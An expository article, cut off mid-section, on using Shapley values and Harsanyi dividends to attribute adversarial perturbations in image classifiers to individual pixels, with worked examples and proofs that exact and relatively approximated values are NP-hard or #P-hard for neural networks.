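# Shapley values for adversarial perturbations: why exact decomposition is intractable and how it is approximated

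## Treating an adversarial perturbation as a cooperative game

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it. A person may see no difference between the two images, while the network labels the first a dog and the second a bird. The change usually alters thousands of pixel values at once. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants, offers one way to measure how much each change contributed to the error. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) applied this rule to adversarial perturbations and then used it to sort the perturbed pixels into perturbation components, groups of pixels that depend strongly on one another for their effect. They describe both computations as NP-hard, a formal kind of intractability, and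 approximate them.

### Classifiers, scores and attacks

An image classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so n is 150,528. The network computes a score for each category from these numbers, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. A final step called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but Wang and colleagues use the scores before softmax. The difference between two of these scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two categories' probabilities, so a category that scores 7 points higher than another has about 1,100 times its probability.

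A targeted attack starts with an image x of true category ℓ and a different target category t. The attacker looks for a perturbation d, a list of n numbers to add to x, that makes the network classify x + d as t. Every entry of x + d must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. Wang and colleagues used "bird" as the target in their experiments on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs. On CelebA, a collection of faces, one attack made a network classify a person wearing glasses as not wearing them.

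The perturbation also has to be small, and two measures of its size are common. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity size is the largest entry, ignoring signs. A perturbation with the three entries 0.02, −0.03 and 0.06 has an L2 size of 0.07 and an L-infinity size of 0.06. The choice of measure affects where the changes fall. Once one entry has reached the maximum, an attacker using L-infinity can raise all the others to the same level without increasing the perturbation's size, so such perturbations often cover the whole image. Under L2, every nonzero entry adds to the size, so it is more effective to concentrate the changes where the network responds most.

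The attacker looks for the smallest d that makes the network output t. This constraint is hard to optimise directly, so attackers usually minimise the size of d plus a constant times a penalty for not reaching t. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the penalty is the highest score among the other categories minus the target's score, and it stops decreasing once the target leads by a chosen margin. Wang and colleagues used this attack for L2 perturbations and the Basic Iterative Method for L-infinity ones.

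### The score game

By the time the analysis begins, the attack is over and d no longer changes. Wang and colleagues treat each entry of d as a player in a cooperative game. The word "player" is borrowed vocabulary, since a perturbation pixel chooses nothing: it is either applied or left out. (A perturbation pixel here means one entry of d, so one location in a colour image supplies three of them.) A coalition S is the set of perturbation pixels applied in one run of the network. To find its worth, one keeps the entries of d that belong to S, sets the rest to zero, adds the result d_S to the image and reads off two scores:

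z(S) = g_t(x + d_S) − g_ℓ(x + d_S)

Here g_t is the score of the target category and g_ℓ is the score of the true category. For the empty coalition, z(∅) is the worth of the unperturbed image, and it is negative when the network classifies that image correctly. For the coalition N of all pixels, z(N) is the worth of the full adversarial image. The Shapley values divide the difference z(N) − z(∅) among the pixels.

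The score game compares only two categories, the target and the true one. A positive z(N) means that the target has overtaken the true category, but in a network with many categories a third could still outscore both. Wang and colleagues also define an attack-cost game, in which the players are regions of the image and the worth of a coalition is the size of the perturbation an attack needs in those regions. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also uses a game among the parts of a perturbation to study attacks that carry over from one network to another.

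### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". One of his examples is a market for gloves in which a matched pair sells for one dollar and a single glove is worthless. One person owns a left glove, two people own a right glove each, and the three arrive in random order. The owner of a right glove completes a pair only by arriving second, right after the owner of the left glove, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each right-glove owner therefore has a value of 1/6, and the left-glove owner has a value of 2/3.

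In the score game, a pixel arrives when its perturbation is switched on. Starting from the original image, we switch the pixels on one at a time in some order and record how much z changes at each step. The Shapley value of pixel i is the average change in z from switching it on, taken over all n! orders. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, point out that other weightings of the orders also divide the total completely, and that only equal weights give the Shapley value.

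Many orders put the same set S in front of pixel i, and collecting them gives the usual formula:

φ(i) = sum over all S not containing i of  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  ( z(S ∪ {i}) − z(S) )

The factorial factor is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order. It equals 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size |S| that leave out i. Choosing a size from 0 to n − 1 and then a coalition of that size without i, both uniformly at random, therefore gives the same average.

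Wang and colleagues justify their choice by four properties that the Shapley value alone satisfies together.

- Linearity: if the worth in one game is the sum of the worths in two others, each player's value is the sum of its values in those two. Since z is one score minus another, a pixel's value in the score game equals its value for raising the target score minus its value for raising the true-class score.
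- Dummy: a player that changes the worth of no coalition receives zero.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Efficiency: the values add up to z(N) − z(∅), with nothing left over.

The dummy property above follows the definition in *The Explanation Game* (2019). Wang and colleagues use "dummy" more broadly, for a player that adds its own stand-alone worth to every coalition it joins. Such a player receives that worth as its Shapley value. Their condition, r(S ∪ {i}) = r(S) + r({i}), can hold for S = ∅ only if the empty coalition is worth zero. The score game meets this requirement if z(∅) is subtracted from every coalition's worth, which leaves all Shapley values unchanged.

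### Dividends and a three-pixel example

Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, show which pixels depend on which, a detail that Shapley values lose by averaging. A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. The computation starts with the empty coalition, whose dividend is z(∅). A single pixel's dividend is the change it causes alone, and a larger coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all its proper subsets, including the empty one. The dividends of all subsets of a coalition S therefore add up to its worth, z(S).

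In this example with invented numbers, a perturbation has three pixels, A, B and C. On the original image, the true category scores 9 and the target 2, so z(∅) = −7. With all three pixels applied, the true category scores 4 and the target 7, so z(N) = 3. Defining the full game takes eight runs of the network, one for each subset of the pixels.

| Pixels applied | Worth z(S) | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
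| none | −7 | −7 |
| A | −5 | 2 |
| B | −4 | 3 |
| C | −7 | 0 |
| A and B | −4 | −2 |
| A and C | −1 | 4 |
| B and C | −4 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 |

Pixel C alone leaves z at −7, and adding it to B doesn't change z either. Adding it to A, however, raises z from −5 to −1, so A and C have a joint dividend of 4. The effects of A and B overlap. Separately they raise z by 2 and 3, but together they raise it by only 3, so their joint dividend is −2. The last dividend, 3, is an effect that appears only when all three pixels are present.

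The six possible orders give these changes in z:

| Order of joining | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Every row adds up to 10, the distance from −7 to 3, so the averages do too. On its own, B has the largest effect of any pixel and C has none, but both have a Shapley value of 3. C changes the worth of some coalitions, so it is not a dummy player.

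The dividends lead to the same values by a shorter route. In any order, the dividend of a coalition enters the running total at the moment when its last member joins, since only then are all its members present. In a random order each member is equally likely to be the last. Each member of a coalition T therefore collects T's dividend with probability 1/|T|, and a pixel's Shapley value is the sum, over all coalitions that contain it, of the dividend divided by the coalition's size. For the three pixels this gives:

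- A: 2 − 2/2 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 4
- B: 3 − 2/2 + 0/2 + 3/3 = 3
- C: 0 + 4/2 + 0/2 + 3/3 = 3

Il Idrissi and colleagues state this equal split as a theorem and trace it to Harsanyi's work of 1963. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) instead derives it from additivity, by writing the game as a sum of simple games, one per coalition, and dividing each equally among the coalition's members. No pixel receives the empty coalition's −7, so the values add up to z(N) − z(∅) rather than z(N).

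### Why a gradient or a pixel's size is no substitute

A gradient takes much less computation. One forward and one backward pass through the network give, for every pixel, the rate at which z changes when that pixel changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the pixel's entry in d estimates the effect of applying that entry in full. For a purely linear network, the estimate is exact and equals the Shapley value. Wang and colleagues object that in other networks a gradient describes a pixel's effect in only one context, whereas the Shapley value covers all contexts.

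The example can show how much the context matters. The eight worths do not determine how the network behaves between them, so suppose that it follows the simplest smooth formula that agrees with all eight. If a, b and c are the fractions of each perturbation pixel applied, that formula is

z = −7 + 2a + 3b − 2ab + 4ac + 3abc

with the dividends as coefficients. At the original image, where a = b = c = 0, the rates of change for A, B and C are 2, 3 and 0. At the full adversarial image they are 7, 4 and 7. The first set adds up to 5 and the second to 18, while the attack moved z by 10. Pixel C looks irrelevant at one end and tied for most important at the other. Integrated gradients, a method that sums gradients along the straight line between the two images, removes the dependence on a single point, but it is a different attribution from the Shapley value.

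The size of a perturbation at a pixel is a still weaker guide, because it describes the attacker's change but not the network's response. If A, B and C have the entries 0.02, −0.03 and 0.06 from the earlier calculation, C's entry is three times the size of A's, but its Shapley value is smaller. A large entry at a pixel the network ignores would have a Shapley value of zero. Wang and colleagues observed a similar gap in the attack-cost game. For one photograph of a girl, the L-infinity perturbation spread evenly over the image, but the regions with high Shapley values lay mainly on her face. For L2 attacks, size and Shapley value usually resembled each other, so size can sometimes stand in for Shapley value, but one has to compute both to know when.

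### What it means for a pixel to be absent

A coalition's worth depends on what replaces the missing players in the network's input. In the score game, a pixel whose perturbation is missing keeps its original value. This makes φ(i) a baseline Shapley value in the terminology of *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), meaning that an absent input takes its value from a fixed reference input. Here, the input to explain is x + d and the reference is x.

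Sundararajan and Najmi show that other choices give different answers, though each satisfies the Shapley axioms for its own game. A popular alternative fixes the inputs that are present and averages the model's output over data that agree with them. In one of their examples, the model computes y² and ignores a second input x, but in the data x = 5 occurs only with y = 5. Knowing x then reveals y, and x receives half the credit. They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs. The averaging method gave non-zero values to the seven ignored inputs, while the baseline method gave them zero. They therefore argue that the uniqueness theorem does not establish a single Shapley value for explaining a model. Il Idrissi and colleagues agree, and add that the axioms govern only how coalitions' worths are combined, so satisfying them does not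 correct a badly chosen worth.

This criticism weakens the claim of Wang and colleagues that the four properties make their attributions more trustworthy than other methods. It has less force against their choice of reference. In ordinary image explanation, the reference is often an arbitrary picture, such as a black square, and a different picture would give different values. For an attack, the natural reference is the original image x, because the question concerns the change from x to x + d. The weight given to partial perturbations is still open to dispute. The attacker only submits the full x + d, but most of the average comes from images containing only part of d, which nobody would use in an attack.

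### P, NP, NP-hard and #P-hard

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case computing time grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One such problem is deciding whether some coalition of at most k perturbation pixels makes z positive. Checking a proposed coalition takes one run of the network, but finding one that works may take a long search.

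A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false but nobody has disproved. A problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard") if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. One such count is the number of coalitions of at most k pixels that make z positive. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one does.

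## Why exact Shapley values are intractable for neural networks

Wang and colleagues describe computing the Shapley values of a perturbation as NP-hard. The usual justification is the enormous number of coalitions, which does not by itself show that the problem is hard. People often use "NP-hard" without distinguishing three claims: that the formula has exponentially many terms, that an algorithm that can only run the network must run it on every coalition, and that the problem stays hard for an algorithm that can also read the network's weights. Only the third is NP-hardness in the technical sense, and it needs its own proof.

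### Exponentially many terms

A perturbation with n pixels as players has 2^n coalitions. For 64 players, that is about 1.8 × 10^19 coalitions, and a computer evaluating a million per second would take about 585,000 years to evaluate them all. For 150,528 pixels, the number of coalitions has more than 45,000 digits.

A formula with many terms can sometimes be computed without evaluating them all. The sum of all n Shapley values, written out, contains the worth of every coalition, but by the efficiency property it equals z(N) − z(∅), which takes two runs of the network. In a linear network, adding a pixel changes the worth of every coalition by the same amount, so one term of the pixel's formula gives the whole average. Ruling out such shortcuts for neural networks in general requires an argument about algorithms, not just a count of terms.

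### An algorithm that can only run the network

Suppose an algorithm can choose a coalition S, run the network and read off the worth z(S), but cannot look inside the network. The Shapley value φ(i) of pixel i is a weighted sum of the worths of all coalitions, and every weight is nonzero. The weight of z(T) is (|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n! if T contains i, and −|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! if it does not.

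Suppose the algorithm returns φ(i) after evaluating every coalition except one, T. A second game is identical except that T is worth 6 points more. The algorithm gets the same numbers in both games, so it returns the same answer, but the true values of φ(i) differ by 6 times T's coefficient, so the answer is wrong in at least one game. An exact algorithm therefore needs all 2^n evaluations, even if it chooses each coalition based on earlier results.

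In the three-pixel example, raising the worth of the coalition of A and C from −1 to 5 changes all three Shapley values. The coalition's worth has a coefficient of 1/6 in the values of A and C and −1/3 in the value of B. A's value therefore rises from 4 to 5, B's falls from 3 to 1, and C's rises from 3 to 4, while the total stays at 10.

One might object that a real network could not change at a single coalition and nowhere else. It can, with one extra unit of the most common kind. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let a_j be 1 if pixel j is applied and 0 if it is not, and consider the unit

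ReLU( sum of a_j over T − sum of a_j outside T − |T| + 1 )

The expression in brackets is 1 for T itself and falls by 1 for every missing member of T and every additional pixel, so the unit outputs zero for all other coalitions. Adding 6 times this unit to the target score turns the first game into the second. Knowing that the network consists of ReLU units therefore doesn't help unless one also knows a limit on its size.

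This argument holds whether or not P equals NP, but only if the answer must be exact. With 64 players, a coalition of 31 others has a weight of about 1.7 × 10^−20 in a pixel's average, so leaving it out would hardly matter in practice. The argument also assumes that the network's weights are hidden, but someone analysing an attack on their own network can read them. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that earlier exact methods for neural networks enumerate all coalitions, while their own method uses the network's weights to bound many coalitions at once.

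### Weighted majority games

Computing exact Shapley values remains hard even when the network's weights can be read, and the proof starts with voting. In a weighted majority game, each player has a whole number of votes, called its weight, and a coalition wins if its weights add up to at least a quota q. A winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0. Researchers have used such games to analyse the International Monetary Fund, among other bodies (Kakimura and Terai, 2025, *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*). When players join in a random order, exactly one of them turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A player's Shapley value, called the Shapley–Shubik index in this setting, is the probability that it is that player.

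Suppose players A, B, C and D have weights 5, 3, 6 and 1 in a voting game with a quota of 9. D changes the result only when the players before it weigh exactly 8 in total, which happens only when they are A and B. D arrives after A and B but before C in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/12. If the quota were 11, the players before D would have to weigh exactly 10, which no combination of A, B and C does. D would then be a dummy player with a Shapley value of zero.

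Whether D is a dummy is thus a question about adding numbers. The subset-sum problem asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target s, and it is NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard). It becomes a voting game if the numbers are the players' weights, one more player has weight 1, and the quota is s + 1. The added player changes whether a coalition wins only if that coalition weighs exactly s, so it has a non-zero Shapley value if the subset-sum problem has a solution and is a dummy otherwise. *Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) cites a result of this kind for weighted voting games, that even checking whether a player's Shapley value is non-zero is NP-complete.

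The opposite question, whether the player is a dummy, is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a coalition whose result changes when the player joins. The distinction between NP and coNP doesn't matter for computing Shapley values, because an algorithm that answers one question also answers the other.

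Reading the weights saves some work. Kakimura and Terai cite an algorithm by Klinz and Woeginger whose running time still grows exponentially, like n² × 2^(n/2). For 64 players that is roughly 1.8 × 10^13 steps, about a million times fewer than the number of coalitions. The lower bound for algorithms that can only make queries therefore does not apply once the weights are known.

### A network that simulates the vote

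Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) extend this hardness result to neural networks in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They study several versions of the Shapley value, including the baseline version, which covers the score game. Their construction uses an example of all ones and a reference of all zeros, so the network's input has a one for each player present and a zero for each player absent.

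The network is a single sigmoid unit. The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at u = 0. If s is the total weight of the players present, the network computes

f = σ( 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε) × (s − q + ½) )

for a very small number ε. Since all weights are whole numbers, s − q + ½ is at most −½ for a losing coalition and at least ½ for a winning one. The output is therefore at most ε if the coalition loses and at least 1 − ε if it wins.

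If player i is a dummy, adding i never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so the output rises by at most ε each time, and φ(i), the weighted average of these changes, is also at most ε. If i is not a dummy, adding i to at least one coalition raises the output by at least 1 − 2ε. That coalition's weight in the average is at least 1/C, where C is n times the largest binomial coefficient of n − 1. All other changes are zero or positive, so φ(i) is at least (1 − 2ε)/C. This is greater than ε as long as ε is less than 1/(C + 2), and comparing φ(i) with ε then tells us whether i is a dummy. Marzouk and colleagues bound the rise by 1 − ε and choose ε = 1/(C + 1), which is slightly too large for the bound of 1 − 2ε. Their theorem still holds, because a slightly smaller ε fixes this step.

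For 64 players, C is about 5.9 × 10^19, but the network contains only its logarithm, so the factor in front of the bracket is about 91. The network's description stays short as the number of players grows, so an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for baseline Shapley values of sigmoid networks would therefore identify dummy players in polynomial time. Marzouk and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists unless P = coNP, which is equivalent to P = NP.

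They also prove the result for recurrent ReLU networks, which process their inputs one at a time. Such a network can add up the votes as they arrive and compare the total with the quota at the end. This reproduces the voting game exactly, so a player is a dummy precisely when its Shapley value is zero.

### Two ReLU units are enough

Many image classifiers are feed-forward networks with ReLU units, in which information passes through the layers once. The introduction by Marzouk and colleagues lists ReLU networks among the intractable models, but their baseline theorem covers only feed-forward sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks. The same reduction works for feed-forward ReLU networks with an even simpler formula:

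v = ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q)

If the coalition loses, s is at most q − 1, so both brackets are zero or negative and v is 0. If it wins, both brackets are zero or positive, so v is (s − q + 1) − (s − q) = 1. A network with one hidden layer of two units can therefore represent any weighted majority game exactly.

An image classifier takes pixel values as inputs rather than ones and zeros, but its first layer can account for this. If pixel j has original value x_j and perturbation d_j, its input is x_j without the perturbation and x_j + d_j with it. The first layer can multiply this input by w_j/d_j, where w_j is the pixel's number of votes, and subtract the constant w_j x_j/d_j. The pixel then contributes 0 without the perturbation and w_j with it. This works for every perturbation without zero entries.

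Let the perturbations of A, B, C and D in the four-player game be 0.02, −0.03, 0.06 and 0.01. The first-layer weights are then 250, −100, 100 and 100. Applying A and B raises the total by 250 × 0.02 + (−100) × (−0.03) = 8, and applying D as well brings it to the quota of 9.

To complete the classifier, let v be the score of the target category and ½ the constant score of the true category. The unperturbed image has z(∅) = −½, so the network classifies it correctly. The full perturbation reaches the quota and has z(N) = ½, so the attack succeeds. The constant ½ cancels out of every marginal contribution, so the pixels have the same Shapley values as the voters. An algorithm that computed exact Shapley values for such networks in polynomial time would therefore solve the subset-sum problem in polynomial time. Computing exact Shapley values for the score game is thus NP-hard for feed-forward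 ReLU networks, even with a single hidden layer of two units.

A smaller perturbation does not make the problem easier. Dividing every entry of d by 1,000 multiplies the first-layer weights by 1,000, which adds only about ten binary digits to each. Even ranking two pixels is NP-hard. If we add a fifth pixel that the network ignores, its Shapley value is zero, so deciding whether D ranks above it is the same as deciding whether D's value is positive. These results do not settle whether finding perturbation components is also NP-hard, because components depend on interactions rather than on single Shapley values.

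### Counting results and the games they cover

The reduction from subset sum uses only whether a Shapley value is zero, but the exact value contains more information. In a voting game, n! times a player's Shapley value is the number of orders in which that player completes a winning coalition. Kakimura and Terai report that Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing this index is #P-complete. The problem is #P-hard, and the number of orders is itself the kind of count that defines #P. In *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) showed that the result holds even under a more restrictive type of reduction. They also studied the problem of deciding in which of two voting games a given player has the higher index, which is complete for PP, a class that includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all candidate solutions are correct.

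Two ReLU units reproduce a voting game exactly, so these results also apply to the score game. Computing a pixel's exact Shapley value is #P-hard for feed-forward ReLU networks, and so is counting the partial perturbations that fool the network. In the constructed classifier, these perturbations are the winning coalitions. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) shows that counting winning coalitions is #P-complete, by a reduction from the counting version of subset sum.

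Other #P-hardness results concern games in which absent inputs do not take a fixed value. One version of SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based explanations, averages the model's output over the absent inputs. For this version, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when inputs are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output over all inputs. Computing that expectation is #P-hard for logistic regression, and hence for sigmoid networks, even when every input is binary, with both values equally likely.

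One half of their proof uses the fact that the Shapley values add up to the model's output for the example minus its average output, so anyone who can compute the values can also compute the average. For a yes-or-no model with n inputs set by fair coin tosses, the average gives the number of input combinations that produce a "yes". *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives this count as 2^n times the difference between the model's output for the example and the sum of the Shapley values.

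The shortcut fails in the score game, where the values add up to z(N) − z(∅), which doesn't include an average. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (Kara, Olteanu and Suciu, 2023) uses the formula "X1 and (X2 or not X3)", which is true for 3 of the 8 possible inputs. If absent variables are set to 0 and present ones to 1, the Shapley values of X1, X2 and X3 are 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6. Their sum is 1, the formula's value at all ones minus its value at all zeros, and doesn't depend on how many inputs make the formula true. If absent variables are instead averaged over 0 and 1 with equal probability, the values add up to 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, and the count can be recovered as 8 × (1 − 5/8) = 3.

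Kara and colleagues show that computing Shapley values with a fixed reference is exactly as hard as counting the inputs that make a formula true, for every class of formulas that allows variables to be replaced by groups of new variables joined by "or". Their proof uses the Shapley values of the formulas produced by this replacement. This gives a second way to prove #P-hardness for a fixed reference, without using voting games.

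*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for binarized neural networks, which it defines as networks with binary inputs and a single hidden layer. The proof is a reduction from counting the solutions of 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, but it again assumes that absent inputs follow a uniform distribution. The table below shows which game each result covers.

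| Source | Model | What replaces an absent input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Papadimitriou | weighted majority game | no votes | #P-complete |
| Marzouk and colleagues | feed-forward sigmoid network | fixed reference | not polynomial unless P = coNP |
| Marzouk and colleagues | recurrent ReLU network | fixed reference | coNP-hard |
| Kara and colleagues | logical formulas that allow the "or" replacement | the value 0 | as hard as counting |
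| Van den Broeck and colleagues | logistic regression, sigmoid network | average over independent inputs | #P-hard |
| *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* | binarized network, one hidden layer | average over uniform inputs | #P-hard |

Mixing up the rows can lead to false conclusions. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing SHAP values is NP-hard even for a model that returns one of its inputs, if the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which they all depend on one common variable. With a fixed reference, the values for the same model are trivial to compute, because the input it returns receives the whole difference and every other input receives zero. A paper that cites the NP-hardness result to show that the score game is hard is therefore citing a theorem about a different game, although the conclusion also holds for the score game.

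### Easy cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the problem is hard for a particular trained network. The networks in the proofs encode arithmetic puzzles, and no theorem above is about networks trained on photographs or perturbations produced by a particular attack. Boetius and colleagues also note that #P-hardness leaves open whether the values can sometimes be computed efficiently in practice.

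Even in voting games, Shapley values are easy to compute when the weights are small. One can build a table that counts the coalitions of each size k and each total weight s below the quota. Players are added to the table one at a time, and each either stays out of a coalition or joins it, raising the coalition's size by 1 and its weight by the player's votes. To find the Shapley value of player i, one builds the table for the other players, counts the coalitions of each size that would reach the quota only if i joined, multiplies each count by the usual factorial coefficient, and adds the results. In the four-player game, the table for A, B and C has one such coalition for D, with size 2 and weight 8, so D's Shapley value is 1 × 2! 1!/4! = 1/12.

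Kakimura and Terai speed up this method with fast polynomial multiplication and compute the values of all players in time proportional to n q log q. With 64 players and a quota of 30,000, this takes seconds on an ordinary computer. With 20-digit weights, the quota can have 20 digits or more, and the table becomes impossibly large. The method doesn't contradict NP-hardness because its running time is polynomial in the quota but exponential in the quota's number of digits.

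Networks usually store numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit format represents all whole numbers exactly only up to about 16.8 million, and the table is manageable for quotas below that. This does not remove the hardness in practice, because other hard networks need only small weights. Marzouk and colleagues prove a hardness result for ensembles of voting decision trees by a reduction from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains three variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true.

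The same idea works with ReLU units. Each variable is represented by a perturbation pixel, which is true if applied, and there is one extra pixel e. For each clause, a first-layer unit computes ReLU(1 − number of true entries), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. A second-layer unit computes ReLU(a_e − number of failed clauses), where a_e is 1 if e is applied and 0 otherwise. This unit outputs 1 if e is applied and no clause fails, and 0 otherwise, so e has a positive Shapley value exactly when the clauses have a solution. Apart from the rescaling by the size of the perturbation, every connection weight is −1, 0 or 1, so restricting the precision of the weights does not make ReLU networks tractable in general.

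Exact Shapley values are tractable for some other kinds of model, whatever their weights. Van den Broeck and colleagues list linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees among the tractable models when inputs are independent, and Marzouk and colleagues prove the same for a fixed reference.

Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for decision trees, even when the inputs interact strongly. A tree applies a series of tests to its inputs and ends at a leaf that holds a number. In the score game, each test compares one input with a threshold, so its result can depend only on whether that input's perturbation is applied. A coalition therefore reaches a given leaf if it contains all of a certain set P of pixels and none of another set Q. Let p and r be the sizes of P and Q. When pixels are added in a random order, a member of P makes the coalition reach the leaf if it arrives after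 the rest of P but before all of Q, which has probability (p − 1)! r!/(p + r)!. A member of Q makes the coalition stop reaching the leaf if it arrives after all of P but before the rest of Q, which has probability p! (r − 1)!/(p + r)!. Multiplying these probabilities by the number at the leaf, with a minus sign for Q, gives the leaf's contribution to each pixel's value. Summing over all leaves gives the exact Shapley values in time that grows with the size of the tree rather than with 2^n.

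Because Shapley values are linear, the method extends to a regression ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees. It doesn't extend to an ensemble that takes a majority vote, for which Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from applying a threshold to the sum of the trees' outputs, since the trees themselves are equally simple in both cases.

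The choice of score also affects whether exact Shapley values are tractable. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a sigmoid to obtain a probability. The Shapley values of the weighted sum are trivial to compute, but those of the probability are intractable, because logistic regression is the same model as the single sigmoid unit in the intractability result of Marzouk and colleagues. Wang and colleagues use scores before softmax, whose Shapley values are easy to compute for any linear classifier. In a deep network, using these scores doesn't remove the difficulty, because the hidden layers already contain the nonlinear units that the proofs require.

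### Relative and absolute error

If exact values are intractable, one can look for an approximation with a guaranteed error bound. A relative guarantee of 10 percent allows an error of up to a tenth of the true value. An absolute guarantee of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.1 points of z for every pixel.

Arenas and colleagues show that approximating a SHAP value to within a relative error can be as hard as computing it exactly. They consider randomised polynomial-time algorithms that, with probability at least 3/4, return an answer within a fraction ε of the true value. Absent inputs again take random values. They prove that, unless NP equals RP, no such algorithm exists for any ε between 0 and 1 when the model is a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (a list of "and" conditions joined by "or"). RP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with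 errors in one direction only, and most researchers believe it is smaller than NP.

The first proof uses the fact that an approximation with a relative error below 100 percent must return exactly zero when the true value is zero, and a positive number when the true value is positive. The proof applies this to the formula "F or x", where F is any formula and x is a new variable. If F is true for every input, x never makes a difference, so its Shapley value is zero. If F is false for some input, x has a positive Shapley value. The approximation would therefore reveal whether F is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

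For formulas without negation, the question is trivial because it can be answered by setting all variables to false. Arenas and colleagues prove the same negative result for these formulas, even when each condition has at most two variables. Their argument is longer and relies on the difficulty of approximating the largest fully connected group of points in a network. They also prove that, under similar assumptions, no efficient algorithm can decide which of two variables has the smaller SHAP value.

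Whether Shapley values can be approximated efficiently also depends on the game. Kara and colleagues point out that Shapley values in certain database problems, where an absent record is left out, have efficient randomised approximations with a relative guarantee, whereas SHAP values have none even for very simple formulas. Applying the theorems of Arenas and colleagues to the score game therefore requires a separate argument.

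The two-unit construction shows that Shapley values for ReLU networks are also hard to approximate with a guaranteed relative error. Pixel D's Shapley value is positive if the subset-sum problem has a solution and zero otherwise. An approximation with a relative error below 100 percent would distinguish the two cases, so a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed it would imply that P equals NP. Kakimura and Terai cite a similar result for voting games, where approximating the Shapley–Shubik index within a constant factor is intractable unless P equals NP.

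The argument does not apply to a fixed absolute error. With 64 players, a pixel that is not a dummy can have a Shapley value as small as 1.7 × 10^−20 in the two-unit network. An algorithm with an absolute error of 0.01 may return zero for both this pixel and a dummy, so its answers do not solve the subset-sum problem. Sampling random orders achieves a fixed absolute error with a manageable number of network runs, provided that the changes in z stay within known limits. The absolute error would have to be exponentially small to distinguish a dummy from every other pixel.

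An absolute error guarantee is useful only if the error is small relative to the Shapley values. If an attack raises z by 10 points and the image has 150,528 perturbation pixels, the average Shapley value is about 0.00007. An error of 0.01 would be about 150 times that average, too large for the estimates to show which pixels mattered. If the same 10 points were divided among 64 players, the average would be about 0.16, and estimates with an error of 0.01 could distinguish many of the players.

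## How interaction between perturbation pixels is measured

Shapley values divide the effect of an attack among the perturbation pixels, but they don't show which pixels depend on one another. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels that contribute nothing directly but together form a curve that fools the network. To find such groups, they measure interaction by comparing the Shapley value of a merged group with the values of its members. The same research group uses a slightly different formula in its work on transferable attacks. For two pixels like those in the illustration, one formula indicates full cooperation and the other indicates none.

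### Perturbation components and the merging interaction

A perturbation component is a set of perturbation pixels that interact strongly with one another and only weakly with pixels in other components. Components can't overlap, and some pixels may not belong to any component. The definition doesn't quantify "strong" or "weak", or specify a quantity that the best division would maximise. In practice, a clustering algorithm forms the components by merging neighbouring pixels or groups whose interaction is larger than a threshold.

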